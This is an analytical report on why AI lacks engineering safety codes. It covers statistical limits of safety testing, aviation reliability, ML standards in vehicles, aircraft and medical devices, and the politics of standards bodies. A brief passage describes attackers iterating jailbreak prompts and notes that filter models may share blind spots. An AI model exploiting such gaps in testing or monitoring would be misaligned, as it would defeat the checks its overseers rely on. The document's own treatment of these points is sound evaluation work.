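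Kaur applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful answers 59 percent of the time, so that result would be weak evidence that a model's failure rate was that low. A model with a true rate of one in 100 would do so only 0.5 percent of the time. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The harm rates in this analysis are assumptions, but the arithmetic holds whatever the true rates are.

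Running three million tests may be feasible if the prompts are short and a computer can score the answers. But if each test took an hour, 3 million would take 342 years on one copy of the model, or about four months on 1,000 copies. Somebody would also have to check that the scoring was correct.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of tests needed, but the rule of three ignores it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include such knowledge when they have seen no failures. A builder can learn a lot from a single pressure test because they already know the strength of the steel and the thickness of the wall. Testers know much less about the inside of a language model. Another method, which *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) discusses for AI agents, is to break a rare failure into stages. If an agent has to pass through three stages to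 cause harm, with a one in 100 chance of passing each, the overall probability is one in a million, but a few thousand tests per stage might be enough to estimate it. This works only if testers know the stages and can start runs from each of them.

### When users search for failures, or use shifts

The rule of three applies to future cases that resemble the test cases and arise in the same random way, but attackers do not choose prompts at random. Suppose that one prompt in 10 million makes a model give dangerous instructions. A random sample of 3 million prompts would contain no such prompt about 74 percent of the time. An attacker can keep adjusting a prompt based on the model's replies, and needs to succeed only once. The attacker can then reuse the prompt or post it online, and the model may fail nearly every time someone copies it. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that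 collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

Ordinary changes in use cause the same difficulty without any attacker. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate for a different set, unless there is reason to think the two are related. All the harmful cases could be among inputs that the test almost never included but users send constantly. When Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks consist of hostile requests by design, so they may be closer to what real attackers send.

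Test prompts are often not independent of each other, either. Authors of benchmarks tend to write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are. With families of 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. A thousand prompts then carry about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 to roughly 0.57 percent.

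Skilled attackers who work for the laboratory can make up some of the loss. Suppose a team finds a dangerous flaw in 90 percent of unsafe models and mistakenly reports one in 10 percent of acceptable models. The team is then nine times as likely to find nothing in an acceptable model as in an unsafe one. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts in an unsafe model and half as often in an acceptable one. The 90 and 10 percent are illustrative, though. A laboratory would have to measure the team's success on a model it knows to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a figure. A hundred attempts by one expert who learns from each reply also count as a single trial, so the rule of three cannot treat them as a hundred clean tests.

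### The same difficulty in aircraft software

Aerospace engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control aircraft, reactors and other life-critical systems. The usual targets were failure probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. At one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. A laboratory running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure, and one failure would be too little evidence to distinguish the system reliably from one ten times worse.

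These figures assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant. Butler and Finelli write that the problem becomes even harder if it varies. They also examined two popular shortcuts. In one, engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, this extrapolation implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

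The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. This works very well if the versions fail independently. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions run on a million inputs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli warn that engineers could test for a century without seeing a joint failure and still overestimate a system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Developers who use one AI model to filter the output of another have a similar problem, because two models with similar training may well miss the same attack.

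Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a laboratory can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many uses of AI also have less demanding targets than flight control, and testing may be enough to show that a customer service chatbot fails less than once in 10,000 conversations of a known kind. A program can also be extremely reliable even if no one can show this by testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly finds that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims.

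Besides testing conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to code, as DO-178C demands, and use mathematical proof to show that a program matches its specification. Johnson and Butler caution in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it. The internal rules of a large language model, however, come from training rather than from programmers, and they do not correspond neatly to requirements. AI developers therefore face the old problem of testing for rare failures without most of the evidence that aircraft engineers use in place of tests.

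### Can a standard settle for stable measurements?

Bisconti and Galisai propose that, because outputs vary, laboratories should stop expecting identical outputs and instead require the measured properties to remain stable within stated limits. A laboratory would first fix the seeds and software versions to obtain a baseline. It would then vary the conditions in controlled ways that reflect real use, for example by changing the wording of prompts or the hardware, and report how much the results change. The developer would supply the test environment so that others could repeat the tests.

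For example, a standard might require a model to refuse at least 97 percent of a defined set of requests and allow results from different laboratories to differ by one percentage point. If one laboratory measures 98.2 percent and another 97.8, the model passes at both, even if no two answers have the same wording. The reply seems right about repeatability, since steel tests also give similar, not identical, figures. Testing a model this way takes more runs per prompt, but *The Instability of Safety* suggests that the first few help, since agreement rose to 95 percent with three runs.

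A model can get a stable verdict and still be unsafe, though. The verdict in that study is the majority of 20 runs, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer in four of them still counts as safe. A standard could report the failure rate instead, but an average over many prompts can also be stable even if a rare and serious failure remains. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that small numbers of runs substantially understate the risk, even with fixed prompts and settings.

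The proposal also does not strengthen the link between test scores and harm. Laboratories could agree to within a tenth of a percentage point on a score that has little to do with accidents. Bisconti and Galisai do not claim otherwise, and they combine the idea with sector thresholds, logs, monitoring after release and rules for retesting. That combination looks workable for a hospital tool with a defined group of patients and a minimum rate of correct diagnoses. It is less convincing for a model that anyone can use for almost anything, because no single sector profile would cover it. Their paper reports no trial in which laboratories applied the scheme.

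### What theory cannot settle

Passing 1,000 tests without a failure does not establish that a model's failure rate is as low as one in a million, and no one can work out the actual rate from theory alone. Current models may be safer in some respects than anyone can prove, or less safe than their test results suggest. Only data from use can reduce this uncertainty, and that requires a reliable count of both harms and queries.

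Nobody yet knows whether a better measurement exists. Researchers may find an internal property of a model that predicts dangerous behaviour as stress predicts the failure of a wall, and they would then need far fewer tests. Bisconti and Galisai report that there is no accepted explanation at present, but they do not show that one is impossible.

Choosing a threshold isn't purely technical, even in principle. Statistics can give the number of tests needed for a target failure rate of one in a million, but people have to decide whether that rate is good enough and who bears the risk if it isn't. Organisations can defend different answers, which may be part of why they write different documents. Historical evidence would be needed to judge how much this contributes compared with commercial interests or slow committees.

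The theory does not rule out engineering standards for some kinds of AI. Most of the difficulties come from open-ended use and frequent change. A neural network with one fixed job, a known range of inputs and no updates between inspections would avoid many of them, although very low failure rates would still be hard to demonstrate.

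## Where machine learning already has engineering standards

Engineers in three regulated fields have been writing rules for neural networks that do one fixed job. Some cars use such networks to spot pedestrians, some hospitals use them to read scans, and researchers are testing them for collision avoidance in aircraft. These fields help explain why there is no general code for AI. If machine learning itself were the whole obstacle, they should have no standards for it either. They should have got further if the obstacle is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use and no established regulator, since they have both.

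### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

Carmakers had two safety standards before machine learning became common in vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 deals with cases where nothing is broken but the system still does something dangerous, for instance because a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI in the safety-related electronics of series-production road vehicles, except mopeds (ISO, 2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

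*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) outlines the steps in ISO/PAS 8800, from identifying hazards, through checking the quality and coverage of the data, to monitoring on the road. The result is meant to support what ISO calls "a convincing safety assurance claim", but an assessor still has to decide whether the claim is convincing.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, goes further and makes the developer's safety case the object of the evaluation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The scope in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that no human supervises the driving. Engineers have also written safety cases for single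 learned components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for part of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians.

In aviation, EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019, called WG-114 at EUROCAE and G-34 at SAE. It is drafting a standard called ED-324/ARP6983. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the existing rules were not enough because they rely on tracing code back to requirements, which nobody can do directly for a trained network.

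The committee responded by limiting the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use it for functions above level C on the scale used in DO-178C, so it excludes every function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) similarly recommended that early uses of machine learning in aircraft rely on fixed models within a defined range of conditions.

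The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing the regulations that would accompany ED-324. It has published concept papers on the evidence it expects and a proposal for detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for neural networks, predicts that regulators will recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance, meaning that manufacturers could meet the rules by following it.

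ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies across industries and describes three ways AI can relate to a safety function (ISO/IEC, 2024): AI may be part of the safety function, a conventional safety function may protect people from equipment that AI controls, or engineers may use AI to develop the safety function. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will probably set them, since its first part is titled "Requirements". The summary of the series by BSI, the British standards body, describes the same three uses and adds general considerations on security threats.

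The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on changes to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new marketing application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024).

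For a program that looks for strokes in brain scans, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided that it still finds a stated share of strokes in a fixed set of test images. Teaching the program to find tumours as well would probably fall outside the plan. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

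In early October 2026 these documents stood as follows:

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published December 2024; ISO appears to have marked it for revision in February 2026 |
| UL 4600, third edition | Vehicles without human supervision | Published March 2023; still the latest edition in June 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
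| EASA's detailed specifications | Aviation | Proposed 10 November 2025 |
| EASA's concept paper, issue 3 | Aviation | Proposed 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety functions in any industry | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Safety functions in any industry | In preparation; comments on the draft of part 3 closed 11 April 2026 |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Medical devices | First final version December 2024; current version August 2025 |

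### A collision-avoidance network, step by step

Aviation has the best worked example of what these documents require. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) applies EASA's requirements to VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

The work starts with the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Engineers usually call it the operational design domain, or ODD. For VerticalCAS, it consists of five variables:

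- the other aircraft's height relative to the pilot's own, from −1,500 to +1,500 feet
- the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft, up to 3,200 feet per minute in either direction
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, with the same limits
- the time until the two are closest, from 0 to 60 seconds
- the system's previous advice, which can take nine values

Developers need evidence for everything inside these limits and some other protection for everything outside them. This list of limits is unusually short, whereas a camera on a car would need a domain that includes weather, light, road layout and pedestrian behaviour. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that EASA requires developers to define the domain but gives no further guidance on how to do it.

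Developers then have to trace the hazard to requirements for the data and the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that regulators tolerate one collision in 100 million flight-hours, and that two aircraft get onto a collision course once in 10,000 hours. The system may then fail in one such encounter out of 10,000. If pilots avoid the other aircraft in nine out of ten cases where the system fails, the system may fail in one encounter out of 1,000. By the rule of three, developers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show this, instead of 30,000.

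The final number works as a pass mark only if the claim about the pilots is true, and that claim would be false in cloud. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for also depending on an assumption, namely that somebody has already used the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle to work out error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars in which drivers may look away until the system prompts them to take over.

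Testing for coverage comes next. EASA wants the test data to cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not say what level is necessary. In an earlier case study by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, people judged coverage by looking at a chart of the data. Stefani and colleagues propose a stricter rule. They cut each variable into intervals, so that every combination of intervals forms a box, and require at least one test in every relevant box:

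coverage = relevant boxes with a test ÷ all relevant boxes = 1

With 100 intervals for height, 32 for each vertical speed, 60 for time and 9 for previous advice, the domain has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 boxes. Their scenarios keep the other aircraft in level flight, so they drop its vertical speed. They also drop the previous advice, because it keeps the system's advice consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. That leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 boxes.

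Physics removes more of them. A pilot who climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute closes the gap by about 53 feet per second. If a near-collision means passing within 100 feet, then with t seconds left it is possible only when the height difference is at most

100 + 53.3 × t feet

With ten seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet, so Stefani and colleagues could remove a box with a gap of 1,000 feet. After also removing encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, they had 76,416 boxes to test. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but reached only 2,001 of these boxes, or 2.62 percent. The data came from earlier projects that were not designed for coverage, so the low figure is not evidence against VerticalCAS. The list of missing boxes is more useful, because engineers can turn it into new tests.

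This step has a numerical pass mark, but applying it requires several judgements. Experts set the interval widths by judgement, and halving all three widths would produce eight times as many boxes. Allowing the other aircraft to climb or descend would increase the number of boxes from 192,000 to about 6.1 million. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart also seems debatable, because faulty advice from the network could send a descending pilot back up towards the danger. A single test per box shows only that somebody tried those conditions. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, so the developer also needs evidence that the advice was right.

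When a system leaves its domain, something else has to take over. If the other aircraft climbs at 4,000 feet per minute, ordinary software can compare that number with the limit and switch to a conventional system. It may be much harder to detect that a car has left its domain. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses the example of a module that detects whether an automated car is still inside its domain, and derives AI safety requirements for the module itself. The module can therefore make the same kinds of mistake as the system it monitors.

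EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" as a fallback is not enough, and UL 4600 assumes there is no such person. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which found that mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the design each meet only some of the certification objectives. A developer has to combine them and argue that no important gap remains.

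After release, the operator has to watch the system for changes. EASA suggests that authorities ask how the operator will detect falling performance, shifts in the incoming data, cyberattacks, misuse and unexpected behaviour. EASA's list doesn't include an error rate at which an aircraft would have to stop using the system. A manufacturer could set one in its own plan, and the authority would have to judge whether it was strict enough.

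### How much of the gap machine learning explains

Aviation offers a fairly clean comparison, because the regulators, the aircraft and the hazards are the same for conventional and learned software. DO-178C covers software up to level A, but the planned machine-learning standard stops at level C. The committee has been working on it since 2019, and EUROCAE once planned to publish it by the end of 2025. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Machine learning therefore seems to be a serious obstacle even where regulators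 and software standards are well established.

Some of the gap between AI and older engineering probably also comes from the generality of the models and the lack of institutions around them. The aviation committee could start from an agreed scale of severity, a known set of functions and a regulator that had to approve the result. Carmakers could extend two standards they already used, and the FDA could add change plans to an approval process manufacturers already went through. Developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent starting point.

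All three fields have both a bounded use and an established regulator, so comparing them cannot show which matters more. A better test would be a general-purpose system under a strong regulator, or a narrow system with no regulator.

These documents also fall short of engineering codes. Applying ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 produces an argument that somebody must judge, ED-324 is a draft, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The existence of a standard does not show that products built to it have fewer accidents.

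### Why the method does not carry over directly

The operating domain is the main difficulty for a general-purpose model. VerticalCAS has five inputs with known limits, but a language model accepts any text. There are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Most are gibberish, but there is no physical law, like the height formula, for identifying the harmless ones. Stefani and colleagues also restrict their method to variables with a natural order, such as height or brightness, and prompts have no such order.

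The restrictions that make the aviation standard manageable would also exclude most general-purpose models. Developers commonly train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The first edition of ED-324 excludes this method, and EUROCAE plans only a report on the gaps by June 2027. EASA addresses reinforcement learning in its latest concept paper, but the paper is still a proposal. Change plans would also help less with general-purpose models. The maker of a stroke detector can say in advance what retraining should improve and test for it, but an update to a general-purpose model may change its behaviour in thousands of uses that the developer never listed.

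A company can still use a general-purpose model for a limited job and define the domain for that job alone. EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output for safety without such a check. For example, an airline might let a language model draft maintenance summaries as long as an engineer compares each one with the original records. The airline would then need evidence that the engineer catches the errors, and that evidence would apply only to maintenance summaries.

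## Who writes AI standards, and why no one body is in charge

The aviation committee has one field to cover, and regulators are waiting for its standard. No organisation has a similar assignment for AI as a whole. At least nine organisations write standards or comparable documents for it, and none can overrule the others. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed 517 entries in a database kept by the AI Standards Hub, a British project. ISO/IEC, IEEE and ITU each accounted for more than 50 entries, though some entries were versions of the same document.

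Having many standards is normal in technology. Schiff cites a 2010 study that found more than 250 standards in the design of a single laptop. Many of those cover separate things, such as the shape of a plug or the format of a wireless signal, so a manufacturer can follow them all. AI standards overlap more, and a company often has to choose between several on the same subject.

### The main bodies and their powers

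ISO and IEC do most of their AI work in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which they set up in 2018. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. A country joins through its national standards body and has one vote, whatever its size.

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, admits people and companies rather than countries. IEEE (2025) counts more than 100 AI-related standards of its own. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that IEEE is not truly international, because its participants are disproportionately based in the United States. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International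 AI Standards Summit* (2025).

Europe has three recognised standards bodies. ETSI covers telecommunications and much of digital security, and many of its members are companies. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies, share an AI committee called JTC 21. It is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows one can be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

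China's TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes for a single government. With that government's backing, it managed to agree on a numerical pass mark in its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services. Testers put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Other countries are unlikely to adopt the test as it stands, because the listed risks include content that violates core socialist values.

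In the United States, NIST publishes guidance and measurement research but does not regulate AI. It houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The government leaves most standards to private bodies and supports their work. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) describes one example, an agreement between NIST and the standards body ASTM International. ASME, which publishes the boiler code, is a partner in the agreement.

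Two industry groups complete the list. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publishes technical reports on managing risk. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, makes benchmarks, including one for safety that covers 12 types of hazard.

| Body | Main task | Who takes part | How it decides | Pace | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | AI standards for all industries | National standards bodies | One vote per country | 18 to 36 months | None unless a law or contract adopts the standard |
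| IEEE | Engineering standards, including AI ethics | Individuals and companies | Ballot with 75 percent approval | Up to four years, with extensions possible | Same as ISO/IEC |
| ITU | Telecommunications and digital technology | States, companies, universities | Mostly consensus | Weeks to months once a text is stable | Same as ISO/IEC |
| ETSI | European telecommunications and digital security | Companies and other organisations | Consensus, or a weighted vote | Depends on the type of document | Voluntary, but can support EU law |
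| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European AI standards | National standards bodies | Weighted national vote | Usually years | Presumption of conformity for harmonised standards |
| NIST and CAISSI | Guidance, measurement and model tests | US government staff, with outside comment | The agency decides | Months to about two years | Voluntary |
| TC260 | Chinese cybersecurity standards | Government, companies, research institutes | Committee approval; the state issues national standards | Months to years | Often voluntary in form, but regulators can rely on them |
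| Frontier Model Forum | Practices for managing frontier risks | Member companies | Agreement among members | No fixed timetable | None |
| MLCommons | Benchmarks | Companies and researchers | Working groups | New versions as needed | None |

### One proposal on its way through ISO and IEC

A project now in progress, ISO/IEC 42007, illustrates why an international standard takes years. It will give guidance to people who design certification schemes for AI systems. SC 42 is writing it in a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The usual route has these stages:

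1. Proposal: a national body or another entitled group submits an outline. Members normally vote for 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five countries must offer experts to do the work.
2. Drafting: the experts write a text and revise it among themselves.
3. Committee draft: the national bodies send comments, and the experts answer them. The committee can repeat this round or skip it.
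4. Enquiry: national bodies vote on a Draft International Standard for 12 weeks and send further comments, usually after consulting companies and other interested groups at home.
5. Approval: if the comments led to technical changes, members vote for another eight weeks on the final text.
6. Publication: ISO and IEC issue the standard, and the committee reviews it at least every five years.

ISO/IEC 42007 has reached the enquiry stage. *International Standards on AI*, a page from OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for measuring instruments used in trade, lists 3 November 2026 as the deadline for comments. If the draft passes without technical changes, it can go straight to publication.

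To pass the enquiry stage, a draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If all 45 of SC 42's participating members voted for or against a draft, and no other members voted, 12 votes against would block it. In practice, the committee also tries to satisfy objectors it could outvote, because it aims for consensus.

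The enquiry and approval votes together take 20 weeks, about a quarter of the shortest schedule, which is 18 months. Most of the rest goes to drafting and comments. The aviation committee's draft received 1,800 comments, which would take 300 hours of meetings at ten minutes each, and a difficult comment can take much longer.

According to Roberts and Ziosi, an outside organisation can get a standard approved faster by bringing a finished specification to ISO/IEC, but the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own practices adopted as the standard. Technical reports are also faster to approve because they set no requirements and so need fewer votes.

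After ISO/IEC 42007 is published, someone will still have to use it to design a certification scheme, choose the requirements that an AI system must meet, and find competent people to check that the system meets them.

### What insiders told the Oxford researchers

Many standards bodies do not publish who proposed or drafted a standard, and no public dataset shows which companies use which standards. Roberts and Ziosi conducted their 50 interviews partly for this reason. They chose people who wrote standards in the traditional bodies, people who worked for rivals such as industry consortia, and people who had to apply the standards in government or business. One interviewee warned that "everything looks like a nail" to some standards-makers, who treat every problem as one for ISO to solve.

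The interviewees generally thought that international standards could help make language models fairer, and they respected the established procedures. But they reported that few companies had adopted the existing AI standards. The exception was ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, which some firms had begun to use. Part of the reason was that consortia and government institutes publish documents on the same subjects, and people felt overwhelmed by the options. Certification was also a problem because developers keep updating their models, so some interviewees preferred to certify the organisation instead.

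SC 42's formal membership is broad, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had ever joined, but active participation is less even. Interviewees said civil society groups, small firms and countries of the Global South were underrepresented. Delegations from richer countries were larger and spoke more, while members from the Global South often abstained. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said large technology companies pay experts to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours.

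Roberts and Ziosi also cite 2022 research by Auld and colleagues, which found that companies outnumbered civil society and academic participants, and that North Americans and Europeans dominated. The interviews are consistent with these findings, but the usual membership figures cannot be used to test them because they count countries, not the people who write the standards.

A large company can get around the rule of one vote per country. Some interviewees said companies with offices in many countries place experts on several national committees, each of which helps decide how its country votes. Other AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent.

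That has changed at least somewhat. OpenAI's head of AI standards was on a panel held in February and recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind told the same panel that her company had not invested heavily in standards before, but that they were now "an utmost priority". She said this was because regulators had referred to standards that did not yet exist, and the company needed them to comply. A panel appearance is weak evidence that a company takes part in committee work, but her explanation fits the views of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, who named regulation as one way to increase adoption.

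Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional bodies such as ISO should not try to standardise the newest technology. They would have these bodies write more general standards on settled problems, such as how an organisation should manage risk, and leave detailed test specifications to government institutes and industry consortia.

The interviews are good evidence of how the process works and where participants think it fails, but much weaker evidence of how common each problem is, because the researchers chose interviewees for variety rather than representativeness. Fairness may also be an unusually hard case, because people disagree about what it means. A committee on protecting model files from theft might find its work easier.

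### Why control stays divided

Governments don't always have to follow international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, countries should base their technical rules on international standards where these exist, but Article 2.4 exempts them when a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A government that thinks an ISO standard protects its citizens poorly can therefore write its own. Roberts and Ziosi cite research that found this exemption leads countries to diverge.

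Civil aviation has a 1944 treaty that requires states to give notice when they depart from the international standards made under it. AI has no equivalent, and one seems unlikely soon. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, said in 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Boilers had no world regulator either, yet most of North America ended up with one code. The lack of a treaty therefore explains why AI has no world authority better than it explains the shortage of common tests.

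AI also brings together professions with different ideas of what a standard is for. Software engineers usually want to know whether a program does what its specification requires. Product-safety engineers ask how it could injure someone, while a discrimination lawyer may ask whether it treated two applicants equally. In the United States, a rule of thumb for equal treatment is that a protected group should be selected at no less than four-fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. If a hiring program accepts 50 of 100 men, it should accept at least 40 of 100 women. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that using a system built to a standard with this rule would be illegal in Britain. ISO/IEC's technical report on bias avoids such conflicts by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, without dealing directly with fairness.

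The same division can appear inside a company. Schiff writes that a risk team may choose NIST's framework, an ethics team may prefer an IEEE standard on well-being, and data scientists may use a narrow test for bias. Each choice can be sensible for its team, but the company then has three ways to assess the same product.

Rivalry between the United States, the EU and China gives governments a reason to keep several standards bodies going. A country gains if the international standard matches what its companies already do, because foreign competitors then have to pay to adapt. China is especially active at ITU. In March 2025 ITU adopted F.748.44, which its supporters call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. According to Stokel-Walker, a Chinese state-backed academy leads work to turn it into a testing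 system. Some major US companies stopped taking part in ITU's work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* links their departure to criticism that weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals.

Chinese officials say China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 general and 49 for particular sectors, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. This is the officials' own count, published in a state newspaper, and it does not show how many companies use the standards. Some cooperation has continued despite rivalry. 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian newspaper report on a Chinese press conference, says Europe adopted an ISO/IEC standard on data quality whose development China led.

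Companies have less reason to agree on safety standards than on standards that let their products work together. Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, told the February panel that a telecommunications company cannot ship a product that does not meet the relevant standard, because the product has to work with everyone else's. AI products come out before the safety standards do, and a chatbot works just as well if its maker uses a different safety test from its competitors.

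AI developers also have much of the knowledge a committee would need, including unpublished test results and details of how their models work. They may keep this secret for commercial reasons, or because disclosing it would help attackers. Consortia and government institutes tend to work more closely with these companies than ISO does, so technical detail often ends up in documents that did not go through an open vote. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told the panel that some shared practices now needed to "graduate into actual formal standards".

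The slow procedure makes this worse. If a developer releases a major model every six months, it will release three to six of them while ISO/IEC completes one standard. ISO/IEC published its vocabulary for AI in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the committee is now adding terms for newer systems. Wider participation can also slow the work. Some interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that new members reopened questions the others had nearly agreed on. Schiff suspects that experts stay away because they expect a long process with little in return, which would leave the committee with less of the knowledge it needs.

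The records and interviews cannot show how much each of these causes contributes. The records list dates, members and votes, but not what the same committee would have done without US–China rivalry or with better information from companies. Interviewees can describe what they saw, but standards writers may prefer to blame absent companies, and companies to blame slow committees. Most of the causes were also present at the same time.

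SC 42 has finished its vocabulary but has not produced a generally accepted safety test for frontier models. The voting rules, the rival countries and the absence of a treaty are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. The lack of a good measurement probably matters, as the theoretical evidence also suggests. But a vocabulary threatens fewer commercial interests than a test that a product could fail, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to weak science and how much to company resistance.

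### Attempts at coordination

ISO, IEC and ITU held the first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi in October 2024 and a second in Seoul in December 2025. ISO had announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries for Seoul, but ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) records about 270 from 49. In their joint Seoul Statement, the three organisations committed to considering social effects and human rights in their standards, widening participation, and working with companies on training and other support. The statement sets no deadlines and does not divide the work between them. It may make later agreements easier, but it does not settle which organisation should write a test for frontier models.

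The summits did lead to a practical tool, a shared catalogue of AI standards. The three organisations proposed it at New Delhi in response to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement. ITU launched it in July 2025 with more than 700 entries, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now gives access to more than 870 standards and related documents, though some of the growth may come from wider coverage rather than new standards.

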